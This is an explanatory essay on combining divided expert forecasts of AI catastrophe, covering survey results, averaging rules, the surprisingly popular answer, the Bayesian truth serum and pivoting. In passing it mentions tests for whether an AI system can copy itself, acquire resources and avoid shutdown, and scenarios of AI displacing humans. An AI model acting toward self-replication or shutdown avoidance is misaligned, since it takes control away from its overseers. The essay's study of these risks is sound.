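# Using predictions of others' beliefs to combine divided expert judgment on AI risk

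## Why is an average not enough when experts disagree about AI catastrophe?

Aggregating expert judgment means asking several experts the same question and combining their answers into one figure. Governments and funders rely on it when data are scarce. It works fairly well when the experts roughly agree, or when events soon show who was right. Neither condition holds when the question is whether artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Well-informed people give probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and most of the forecasts concern 2100.

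Some psychologists and economists have proposed asking each respondent for two answers. The *own forecast* is what the respondent believes, given as a yes or no, a number or a probability. The *meta-prediction* is what the respondent predicts the others will answer. The proposers hope to use the meta-prediction to help decide how much weight the own forecast deserves, especially when a few people hold a view that most of their colleagues reject.

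### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). AI specialists gave a median 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while superforecasters, generalists with a record of top accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments, gave 0.38%. Some readers suspected that the participants had not spent long enough on the arguments. In April and May 2023 the institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

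Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven were "concerned" domain experts, whom the researchers found through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and through the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common. The other eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. For eight weeks, participants in both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

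Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" in which, for at least a million years, world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. Between the start and the end, the median forecast fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. Persuasion accounted for little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

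Each camp could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. Different expectations about the next few years explain little of it either. The participants searched for "cruxes", questions due to resolve by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

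The camps agreed on some large matters. Both thought AI would very likely exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant domains by 2100 (90% for the median sceptic, 88% for the median concerned participant). They also gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, to a group of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The camps also disagreed about what makes a good argument. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived.

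The study measures how far apart the two camps are, but it cannot show how many experts belong to each, because the researchers chose participants for their opinions. Surveys are needed to estimate those numbers.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The best-known survey is the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran among people who had published at leading AI conferences. In one version of its question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no date attached. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% running from 0% to 70%. The mean is about three times the median because some respondents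 gave much higher probabilities than the rest. Wording seems to matter little within this survey. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, three of the four versions of the question produced a median of 5%, and the other produced 10%.

Definitions matter much more when comparing different surveys. If AI systems held all the power while a billion people lived on in comfort, AI Impacts would count this as a catastrophe, provided the loss of power was permanent and severe. The adversarial collaboration would not, because its definition requires population or output to collapse.

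A third definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), through which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry figures, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. The May and June 2026 round defined a catastrophe as AI directly causing the deaths of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's forecast for 2100 as 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. When the institute asked about a smaller event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, the median expert gave 62% by 2050 and the median superforecaster gave 70%, so superforecasters were no more sceptical than experts about harms of this size. The two groups also agree about AI's overall importance. In a round held in April and May, reported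 in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts on average put a 35% chance on AI being as important by 2040 as electricity was, and superforecasters put 34%.

Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, set the threshold for catastrophe between those two levels, at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. They questioned 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers in several rounds and sees a summary of its answers between rounds. In *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a post announcing the results, the team reports that the experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 10% for 18 of the 24 kinds of risk on its list. This doesn't show that experts have become more worried since the AI Impacts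 survey, because the 5% in that survey was for human extinction, while a large enough financial loss counts as a catastrophe here.

Other recent surveys do not ask for a probability. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 researchers and included an open question about their greatest worry. In the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the same team concluded that researchers are for the most part not concerned about it. This is compatible with a median of 5%, because a researcher can give extinction that probability and still worry more about a more immediate problem. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing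 or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, which is an opinion about policy.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. People in the field call a personal estimate of this kind "p(doom)", and according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some of them mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation. Shared definitions would not remove the disagreement, however. In the adversarial collaboration, everyone answered the same carefully worded question, and the camps still ended more than a hundredfold apart. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also find that, across the field, people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often come to very different conclusions about risk.

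### Four ways to combine forecasts

Suppose three experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. Four common rules can combine these estimates into a single number.

The *mean* is the sum of the forecasts divided by three. It suits someone who thinks one of the three experts is right but has no idea which. The *median* is the middle forecast, and people choose it because a single extreme forecast cannot move it.

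To calculate the *geometric mean of odds*, we first convert each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives roughly 0.0010, 0.0101 and 0.25. We then multiply the three odds, take the cube root (0.0136) and convert the result back into a probability by dividing it by one plus itself. Distance on this scale depends on the ratio between odds, so the step from 0.1% to 1% is about as long as the step from 1% to 9%.

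*Weighting by track record* is a mean that gives more weight to forecasters with better past scores. The table shows two versions, one with half the weight on the expert with the lowest forecast and one with half on the expert with the highest. In both, the other two experts get a quarter each. The last two columns show the results when one expert takes a more extreme view.

| Rule | 0.1%, 1%, 20% | 20% rises to 50% | 0.1% falls to 0.0001% |
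|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.0% | 17.0% | 7.0% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 2.1% | 0.14% |
| Weighted mean, half on the lowest forecaster | 5.3% | 12.8% | 5.3% |
| Weighted mean, half on the highest forecaster | 10.3% | 25.3% | 10.3% |

The choice of rule alone moves the answer from 1% to 10%. Which expert has the most influence also depends on the rule. The mean depends almost entirely on the most worried expert. With the geometric mean of odds, a sceptic who moves from one in a thousand to one in a million cuts the group's figure tenfold, and a single answer of exactly 0% makes it zero. Some respondents to the 2023 survey answered 0% and others answered 100%. With both in the sample, the geometric mean gives no result unless the analyst first adjusts those answers.

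### What the forecasts leave out

Choosing a better rule for averaging the experts' forecasts would not be enough, because every such rule uses only the forecasts, and the forecasts don't contain the information we need.

Suppose three experts each start from a 1% chance of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 99. Each then learns something that multiplies the odds by ten, and reports 9%. If all three learned it from the same paper, the group's forecast should be 9%. If each made a separate, independent discovery, the odds should be multiplied by a thousand, and the group's forecast should be 91%. The individual forecasts are the same in both cases, so the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 9% either way. Averaging gives full weight to information that all three experts share, but only a third of the proper weight to a discovery that one of them made alone.

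In Kauk's study, the answers agree closely but may provide little independent evidence. He put the AI Impacts question to 241 large language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human researchers gave. Kauk doubts that these are independent judgments, because the models' answers probably reflect their training data, including published surveys of experts. If he is right, asking another 241 models would add almost no evidence.

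The median can also fail to reflect what only one expert knows. If the expert at 20% saw an alarming test result that the other two had not seen, and moved to 50%, the median would stay at 1%. The median also depends heavily on who takes part. If the two camps in the adversarial collaboration did not overlap, the median of all 22 participants lay in the gap between them, and the organisers could have moved it into either camp by inviting two more people from that side.

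Giving more weight to the most confident experts is not a reliable way to settle the disagreement, because people can be just as sure when they are wrong. It would also favour sceptics whatever the merits of their case, since a forecast of 0.1% already expresses near-certainty that no catastrophe will happen. Asking participants in the adversarial collaboration separately how far they trusted their own numbers would not have helped either, because many on both sides said they were not claiming confident predictions about the distant future.

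Track records would be the natural way to choose between forecasters who disagree, but nobody has one for forecasts about 2100. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of forecasting about advanced AI. Superforecasters earned their name on questions that resolved quickly, and checking whether someone's 0.1% forecasts come true one time in a thousand would take thousands of such forecasts. Short-term accuracy may not distinguish the two groups either. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that experts and superforecasters in the XPT often agreed about near-term developments in AI while disagreeing about extinction.

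### The second question

The participants in the adversarial collaboration already treated one another's opinions as evidence. For each camp, one of the most informative cruxes was whether others in that camp would change their minds about AI risk over time. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would be more likely to take such a change as a sign of surprising new information than to simply follow their friends.

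Meta-predictions use this kind of knowledge to distinguish between situations that produce identical forecasts. In the earlier example, three experts each report 9%. If they have all read the same well-known paper, each will predict that the others also say 9%. But if each has made a private discovery and knows it is private, each will predict that the others say something between the original 1% and 9%.

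The two kinds of answer are easy to confuse, and the Forecasting Research Institute once did so. An early LEAP question asked panellists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The institute then reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. But a panellist who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" gives the same answer as one who thinks that share is only slightly more likely than not. Critics noticed the mistake, and the institute revised both its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel.

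We could ask the expert at 20% in the original trio to predict what the other two will say. If she answers "about 1%", she knows she is in a minority and has kept her view, perhaps because she has evidence that they lack. If she answers "about 15%", she thinks her view is typical, and she may be projecting, that is, estimating others' beliefs too close to her own. Psychologists have often found that people who hold a view think it is more common than people who reject it do. An expert who joined a panel on the recommendation of friends in a like-minded movement has more reason than most to make that mistake.

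Neither answer is conclusive. A crank may know that nobody agrees with him, and a researcher with a real discovery may wrongly assume that others have heard about it. The same doubt applies to the sceptic who estimates 0.1%. He may have learned from experience that elaborate arguments about the future seldom prove right, or he may have spent so much time among cautious forecasters that he mistakes their opinion for everyone's.

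## How can a surprisingly popular answer show that a minority is right?

Suppose we ask a large group of people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most of them know only that it is a big, historically important city in that state, so they answer yes. A smaller number answer no because they remember that the capital is Harrisburg. This *informed minority* is right because it has evidence that the majority lacks, but a majority vote would give the wrong answer.

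Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a way to find the right answer even when the majority is wrong. In one of their studies, 33 people from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) answered fifty questions about whether a given city is the capital of its state. The majority answered yes for both Philadelphia, which is not the capital of Pennsylvania, and Columbia, which is the capital of South Carolina. Asking people how sure they were did not help, because on each question those who voted yes and those who voted no were about equally confident.

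The meta-predictions did differ. On Philadelphia, people who voted yes expected almost everyone to agree, while people who voted no expected to be outnumbered. Someone who knows about Harrisburg can easily see why others would guess Philadelphia. On Columbia, the two sides' predictions were roughly symmetrical, and "yes" received more votes than the group predicted.

The method has four steps:

1. Ask each respondent to vote yes or no.
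2. Ask each respondent what percentage of the group will vote yes.
3. Average these predictions.
4. Compare the average with the actual percentage. If more people voted yes than the group predicted, choose "yes". If fewer did, choose "no".

The answer chosen in this way is the *surprisingly popular answer*, the one that more people gave than the group predicted on average. With two answers, there is always exactly one unless the votes match the predictions, because if "yes" gets a smaller share than predicted, "no" gets a larger one. The surprisingly popular answer can also be the majority's, as when 80% vote yes and the group predicted 70%. Across 490 questions on several subjects, Prelec and colleagues made 21% fewer errors with this rule than with a majority vote.

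### Two possible worlds

To explain why comparing an answer's popularity with its predicted popularity can point to the truth, Prelec and colleagues imagine two possible worlds, one in which Philadelphia is the capital and one in which it is not. In the first, 90% of people see evidence that points to "yes". In the second, 60% still do, because Philadelphia is large and famous either way. Everyone knows these two percentages, but nobody knows which world is real. We add the assumptions that people at first consider the two worlds equally likely, and that each person then sees one piece of evidence and votes accordingly.

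We can work out how far the evidence should move them by taking 100 people from each world. Of these 200 people, 150 see evidence for "yes", and 90 of those 150 live in the world where "yes" is true, so a person who sees this evidence should give "yes" a probability of 90/150, or 60%. The other 50 see evidence for "no". Only 10 of them live in the world where "yes" is true, so a person who sees this evidence should give "yes" a probability of 10/50, or 20%.

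To predict the vote, each person averages the two percentages, giving more weight to the world they consider more likely:

- A yes-voter predicts that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% will vote yes.
- A no-voter predicts that 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66% will vote yes.

The group's average prediction depends on how many people of each sort it contains, and so on which world is real.

| | If "yes" is true | If "no" is true |
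|---|---|---|
| Actual yes vote | 90% | 60% |
| Average predicted yes vote | 0.9 × 78% + 0.1 × 66% = 76.8% | 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66% = 73.2% |
| Majority answer | yes | yes |
| Surprisingly popular answer | yes | no |

The majority votes yes in both worlds, so its verdict can't show which world is the real one. The size of the majority can, but only to someone who knows that 60% is a low vote for "yes" and 90% a high one. The respondents know this, and an outsider can learn it from their predictions. Before looking at their own evidence, respondents would have expected a yes vote of 75%, halfway between 60% and 90%. If exactly 75% did vote yes, the average prediction would also be 75%, so in this example the rule amounts to requiring more than three quarters of the votes for "yes" instead of more than half.

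It is easier for people to make a single prediction of the actual vote than to say what the vote would be in each world, although the second question is more direct. Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, advise against the second question because experiments have repeatedly found that people struggle to reason through hypothetical cases one by one.

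The Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem in 1785 showing that, as a group grows, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right if each voter has a better than even chance of being right, and almost certain to be wrong if each has a worse than even chance. When Philadelphia is not the capital, each voter in the example has a 40% chance of being right, so adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) replaces Condorcet's condition with a weaker one. Evidence for "yes" must be more common when "yes" is true than when it is false, but it may outnumber evidence for "no" in both cases.

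### Why the right answer beats its prediction

Prelec and colleagues prove that if there are two possible answers and respondents reason as the people above did, a large group will on average underestimate the share of votes for the right answer, unless everybody votes for it.

For the proof, let *a* be the share of people who vote yes if "yes" is true, and *b* the share who vote yes if it is false. We first show that *a* is larger than *b*. People who vote yes consider "yes" more likely than people who vote no do, so hearing that a random member of the group voted yes should raise an onlooker's probability that "yes" is true. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence, a yes vote can only do this if it is more common when "yes" is true than when it is false.

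A respondent who gives "yes" a probability of *q* predicts a yes vote of *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*, a weighted average between *b* and *a*. If "yes" is true, the actual yes vote is *a*, and her prediction is too low by (1 − *q*)(*a* − *b*). If "no" is true, the actual yes vote is *b*, and her prediction is too high by *q*(*a* − *b*). Either way, she underestimates the vote for the right answer unless she is certain of it, in which case her prediction is exact. Because no one overestimates that vote, the average prediction for it is also too low.

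Schoenebeck and Tao (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, express the same argument as a chain of inequalities, which is 60% < 66% < 78% < 90% in the Philadelphia example. The first and last numbers are the two possible votes, and the middle two are the two kinds of prediction. Both kinds of prediction are therefore too high if the actual vote is 60% and too low if it is 90%.

The algebra also shows that the right answer's vote share exceeds its predicted share by (*a* − *b*) multiplied by the average probability that respondents give to the wrong answer. In the example, this surprise is 30 points × 0.44, or 13.2 points, in both worlds. When the evidence would be similar whichever answer is right, *a* and *b* are close together and the surprise is small.

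The rule can still give the right answer when respondents fall somewhat short of the ideal. For instance, they may predict the vote only for the world they consider more likely. Yes-voters then predict 90% and no-voters 60%. If "no" is true, the average prediction is 78% against an actual 60%, and if "yes" is true, it is 87% against an actual 90%, so the rule is right both times. Others may find the second question too hard and write down 50%. As Prelec and colleagues note, such answers pull the result back towards the majority's. In the example, the rule would still favor the informed minority's answer until about 57% of respondents did this.

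Questions with more than two answers are harder, because several answers can get more votes than predicted. Prelec and colleagues divide each answer's actual share of the vote by the share that people would have expected before seeing any evidence of their own. An analyst can work out this expected share from how each camp predicts the other's vote. In the example, no-voters predict that 66% will vote "yes", and yes-voters predict that 22% will vote "no". The ratio of these predictions is 3 to 1, which gives expected shares of 75% for "yes" and 25% for "no". If "no" is true, "yes" scores 60/75 = 0.8 and "no" scores 40/25 = 1.6.

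Each answer's score is proportional to the probability that its voters give to the right answer, even though the analyst doesn't know which answer that is. The score for "no" is twice the score for "yes" because no-voters give the truth an 80% probability and yes-voters give it only 40%. The answer with the highest score is guaranteed to be right only if the people who vote for each answer consider it more likely than everyone else does. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the approach to whole rankings, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) extends it to the answers of several language models.

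### Why votes and confidence are not enough

Recording how confident each person is cannot fully replace the second question. Prelec and colleagues prove that no method of combining votes and probabilities can always identify the right answer, because even with an unlimited number of perfect reasoners, the same votes and probabilities can arise whichever answer is right.

The Philadelphia example illustrates this. When "no" is true, the analyst sees that 60% of people vote yes and give "yes" a probability of 60%, while 40% vote no and give "yes" a probability of 20%. A twin question could be about a city nobody has heard of, where people start by giving "yes" one chance in three. Evidence for "yes" reaches 60% of them if "yes" is true and 20% if it is false, and the rest see evidence for "no". By Bayes' rule, those who see evidence for "yes" then give it a probability of 60%, and those who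 see evidence for "no" give "yes" a probability of 20%. If "yes" is true, 60% vote yes, as in the Philadelphia example.

| | Philadelphia ("no" is true) | Twin question ("yes" is true) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual yes vote | 60% | 60% |
| Probability of "yes", according to yes-voters | 60% | 60% |
| Probability of "yes", according to no-voters | 20% | 20% |
| Yes vote predicted by yes-voters | 78% | 44% |
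| Yes vote predicted by no-voters | 66% | 28% |
| Average predicted yes vote | 73.2% | 37.6% |

The first three rows are identical, so any formula that uses only votes and confidence must give the same answer to both questions and get one of them wrong. Only the predictions distinguish the two questions. The proof generalises this example. For any set of votes and probabilities, and any possible answer, Prelec and colleagues show how to construct starting probabilities and a pattern of evidence under which that answer is true and results in exactly those votes and probabilities.

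Confidence may still help on many questions, and an analyst who already knew how common each kind of evidence is in each world wouldn't need the predictions. But people usually consult a panel because nobody outside it knows this. For the hundredfold disagreement over AI catastrophe, the theorem means that the probabilities alone, however many we collect, cannot show which camp is better informed.

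### The Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec introduced the comparison between actual and predicted popularity before the voting rule existed, in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004). He used it for a different purpose, to reward people for honest answers that nobody can check. A company that asks consumers what they think of a new product has no correct answer to compare their replies with, but it can compare each reply with what the other consumers said and predicted.

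Under Prelec's scheme, each respondent gives an answer, predicts how the group's answers will divide, and receives a score with two parts. For the *information score*, we divide the actual share of people who gave the respondent's answer by the geometric mean of the shares the group predicted for it (a mean of shares, not of odds), then take the logarithm. This score is positive if the answer is more common than predicted and negative if it is less common. The *prediction score* rewards accuracy. For each possible answer, we divide the respondent's predicted share by the actual share, take the logarithm, and multiply it by the actual share. The prediction score is the sum of these terms, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. A respondent who is unsure how the vote will go gets the best score on average by reporting the shares she really expects.

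It is less obvious why the information score should make people answer honestly, since they might prefer to guess which answer will be surprisingly common. The following table gives the scores in the Philadelphia example, assuming that everyone else answers honestly. The last two columns show a respondent's expected score, given the evidence she has seen.

| Answer given | Score if "yes" is true | Score if "no" is true | Expected by someone with evidence for "yes" | Expected by someone with evidence for "no" |
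|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | +0.16 | −0.20 | +0.02 | −0.12 |
| no | −0.83 | +0.42 | −0.33 | +0.17 |

People do better by giving the answer their evidence supports. For someone who thinks "yes" is probably true, the possible +0.42 for "no" is not worth the risk of the −0.83 in the other column.

The reason is that the information score measures how much the evidence behind an answer would help the other respondents. Suppose "no" is true, and a no-voter could show everyone else her evidence. A yes-voter's probability for "no" would rise from 40% to 73%, and another no-voter's from 80% to 94%. If we take the logarithm of each ratio of new to old probability (73/40 and 94/80) and average over the group, we get 0.42, which equals the score for "no". A respondent who answers dishonestly in effect offers the others false evidence, and she should expect this to leave them further from the truth,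 on average, than her real evidence would.

Honesty is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which nobody can expect to gain by changing their behaviour if everyone else keeps theirs the same. It is not the only one, because if everybody agreed to say yes when they meant no and no when they meant yes, they would earn the same scores as for honest answers. The original scheme also needs a large group, though Chen and colleagues list several later versions designed for small ones.

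Thirteen years later, Prelec and colleagues showed that the surprising popularity that the truth serum rewards is also a sign that an answer is true. They recommend combining this method with the truth serum on controversial topics, where respondents may try to rig the result. Someone who wants "no" to win could predict a very low vote for it, so that its actual vote looks surprisingly high. Under the truth serum, this would lower their prediction score.

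A modest payment will not stop a respondent who cares a great deal about the outcome from exaggerating. Schoenebeck and Tao address this problem with a design that uses no payments. In their example, members of a university department vote on whether to hire a candidate. Some favour her whatever her quality, some oppose her whatever her quality, and the rest want to hire her only if she is good. The organisers count each committed supporter as having favourable evidence and as predicting no favourable votes at all, which is the combination that helps the candidate most. They do the opposite for committed opponents. Neither group can gain by exaggerating, because the organisers already count its members' answers in their most extreme form. The organisers then compare the favourable vote with the median prediction, which a minority at either extreme cannot move very far. The design works only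 if everyone knows how many committed supporters and opponents there are, and Schoenebeck and Tao prove that this requirement cannot simply be dropped.

Robin Hanson, an economist, doubts that these methods will help people who hold unusual views. In his blog post *Surprising Popularity*, he predicts that people will use the rule to produce standard, safe answers that they can repeat without looking foolish. For a truth that contradicts received opinion, he would prefer something closer to a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. His doubt is reasonable when experts coordinate with one another, because their answers are then hardly independent evidence. But Prelec and colleagues point out that their rule, unlike a market, can be applied to questions that nobody can ever verify. Human extinction would be an extreme case for a market, because nobody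 who bet on it could collect.

### What the proof takes for granted

The theorem rests on four assumptions. First, respondents share a *common prior*, meaning they started from the same probabilities and differ only in the evidence they have seen. Second, they reason by Bayes' rule. Third, there are many of them, and each sees a separate piece of evidence that is independent of the others' given which world is real. Fourth, their combined evidence is enough to settle the question.

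The rule can give only the answer that best fits the available evidence, even when that evidence is incomplete or misleading. Prelec and colleagues suggest making this explicit in the wording of questions about the future. For example, one would ask whether current evidence makes it more likely than not that global temperature will rise by more than some amount, rather than whether it will.

The votes also have to depend on the evidence each person has seen. Suppose everyone starts by giving an event a 1% chance, and some people then see evidence that raises their estimate to 9%. If everyone votes for the outcome they consider more likely, they all vote no, and the votes don't show who saw the evidence. The theorem therefore lets the organisers set a different threshold, such as "vote yes if you put the chance above 5%". Schoenebeck and Tao's questionnaire instead asks the members of the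 department whether talking to the candidate made them more or less inclined to hire her.

Chen and colleagues relax the independence assumption a little. Their method, which starts from probabilities instead of votes, requires only that each person's evidence be nearly independent of almost everyone else's. They think this is plausible for customers who review a product after using it, but not for voters who all follow the same few news sources. AI specialists who have read the same few papers are more like the voters.

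Chance matters a good deal in small groups. If the Philadelphia example had 30 respondents and "no" were true, chance would push the yes vote above the required 75% about 4% of the time, and the rule would give the wrong answer. McCoy and Prelec describe a closer case, in which evidence for an answer reaches 80% of people if the answer is true and 70% if it is false. The threshold is again 75%, but when the answer is false, more than 75% of a group of 30 will still favor it 28% of the time, and the rule will wrongly select it. Prelec and colleagues simulated many random questions with ideal respondents. Individuals were right 75% of the time, majorities 86% of the time, and the surprisingly popular answer almost always when the group was large.

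With only two experts, asking them to predict each other's answers may not help at all. Pan, Chen and Kong (2023), in *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information*, judge each way of combining two recommendations by how far, at worst, its chance of a right decision falls below that of someone who knows exactly how the experts' evidence arises. If the experts' evidence may be correlated in any way, this worst-case shortfall is 50 percentage points for always following the first expert, and predictions cannot reduce it. If their evidence is independent, following whichever expert better predicted the other can cut the shortfall from 50 points to 33. But tossing a coin whenever the experts disagree cuts it to 25, and no use of the predictions can beat that. Similarly, Chen and colleagues construct two cases in which a pair of people give the same probabilities and the same answers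 about each other's beliefs, yet their combined evidence leaves the matter at 50% in one case and rules out one answer in the other.

The assumptions about prior and reasoning matter most for telling an informed minority from one that merely projects its own view. The two camps' predictions can rationally differ, because each person's own evidence is a clue to what others have seen. This is why yes-voters in the example predict a 78% yes vote and no-voters predict 66%. People are projecting when their predictions lean further toward their own view than their evidence justifies.

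Suppose the no-voters are right, as they are about Philadelphia, but badly overestimate how many people agree with them. If they predict a yes vote of less than 33%, instead of 66%, the group's average prediction falls below the actual 60% and "yes" wins. An informed minority can therefore lose because it assumes its knowledge is widespread. A mistaken minority that overestimates agreement loses in the same way, but then the method gives the right answer.

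Projection by the majority has the opposite effect. Suppose "yes" is true and 90% vote for it, but they predict a yes vote of 95% instead of 78%. The average prediction rises to 92.1%, which is more than the actual yes vote, so the rule selects "no". The minority wins without any special knowledge, because the majority overestimated its own size.

Even without projection, a minority's answer can be surprisingly popular because the majority underestimates how many people hold it. Imagine that 5% of people believe a secret society controls the weather. They know how few they are and predict 5%. Everyone else predicts 1% because they have never met such a person. The average prediction is 1.2%, which is below the actual share of 5%, so the belief is surprisingly popular. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that everyone knows how common each opinion would be if it were false. If respondents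 knew that 5% of people would believe in the secret society whether or not it existed, they would all predict 5%, and the belief would not be surprisingly popular.

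## How do the methods work when the answer is a probability?

A yes-or-no vote does not distinguish between an expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and one who puts it at 40%. Researchers have therefore designed methods that combine probabilities with meta-predictions. In most of them, each respondent gives a probability and then predicts the average of everyone else's probabilities.

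### Moving away from what everyone knows

Suppose 100 people want to estimate how often a bent coin lands heads. They all watch the same 30 flips, then each watches ten more alone. A sensible person gives three quarters of the weight to the shared flips and a quarter to her own ten. When we average the 100 estimates, the luck in the private flips cancels out, but the shared flips still have three quarters of the weight. If heads came up too rarely in those 30 flips, the average will be too low, and adding another thousand people won't correct it.

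*Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* (Palley, 2016) proposed a correction called *pivoting*, which moves the average forecast away from the average meta-prediction. *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) tested it on coins of this kind. *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments* (Peker, 2022) gives the fullest derivation. Let *s* be the estimate that the shared evidence supports, *T* the truth, and *w* the weight that each person gives to private evidence (a quarter in the example).

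1. Each own forecast is (1 − *w*)*s* + *w* × (the estimate from private evidence). In a large group the private estimates average out to the truth, so the mean forecast is *x* = (1 − *w*)*s* + *wT*.
2. A respondent who predicts the others' forecasts knows the shared evidence but has to guess what the others saw in private. Her own forecast is her best estimate of the truth, so it is also her best guess about their private evidence. Her meta-prediction is therefore (1 − *w*)*s* + *w* × (own forecast), and the mean meta-prediction is *z* = (1 − *w*)*s* + *wx*.
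3. Subtracting *z* from *x* gives *x* − *z* = *w*(*T* − *x*), and so *T* = *x* + (*x* − *z*)/*w*.

If the mean forecast is higher than the mean meta-prediction, private evidence has raised people's forecasts, but the average is still lower than their combined evidence supports.

Survey organisers rarely know *w*. But *w* cannot be more than 1, so the correction must be at least *x* − *z*, which gives an answer of 2*x* − *z*. Palley and Soll call this the *minimal pivot*. With a mean forecast of 10% and a mean meta-prediction of 7%, it gives 13%. The full correction can be much larger.

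| Weight on private evidence (*w*) | Implied shared estimate (*s*) | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0% | 14.3% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 5.7% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 40% |

A weight above 0.7 would make the shared estimate negative, which is impossible for a probability. So if the model holds, the answer is at least 14.3%, and the minimal pivot's estimate is slightly too low.

Palley and Soll describe pivoting as separating the shared evidence from the private evidence and then recombining them in the right proportions. In a large group this gives the same formula, because the private evidence of many people far outweighs what they share. In a small group the shared evidence still affects the result. With 20 people and *w* = 0.3, the private evidence outweighs the shared evidence by 60 to 7, and the corrected forecast is 18.5% instead of 20%.

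### When only a few people know something

So far we have assumed that everyone has private evidence. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, restates Palley and Soll's formula for a group in which only a share *p* of people do. The correction becomes (*x* − *z*)/(*pw*), so it grows as the informed group shrinks. If a tenth of the panel has private evidence and gives it half the weight, the correction is 20 times the gap *x* − *z*.

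The members of an informed minority on AI risk might instead all have the same evidence, such as a worrying test result that a laboratory has not published. Suppose ten people on a panel of 100 have seen this result and forecast 50%, while the other 90 forecast 1%. The mean forecast is 5.9%. The ten know how the panel divides and predict this mean correctly, but the 90 don't know that the result exists and predict 1%, so the mean meta-prediction is about 1.5%. The right answer is 50%, because the ten know everything the others know as well as the test result. The minimal pivot gives only 10.3%. To reach 50%, we would have to divide the gap by *p*, which here means multiplying it by ten, and nobody outside the panel knows that ten is the right number.

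Rilling recommends doubling the minimal correction, which gives 3*x* − 2*z*, the *neutral pivot*. He proves that two is the largest multiplier that never does worse on average than the plain mean, whatever the values of *p* and *w*. If all values of *p* and *w* between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the neutral pivot comes closer to the right answer than the minimal pivot about 94% of the time. But the proof assumes a large group of ideal reasoners with separate private evidence, so it does not cover the ten people who saw the same test result. For them the neutral pivot gives 14.7%.

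The more serious problem is that the ten could be wrong. If they had adopted a mistaken theory that nobody else had heard of, all 100 people would give the same answers, and pivoting would raise the forecast by the same amount. The model rules this out by assuming that people share a common prior and reason soundly.

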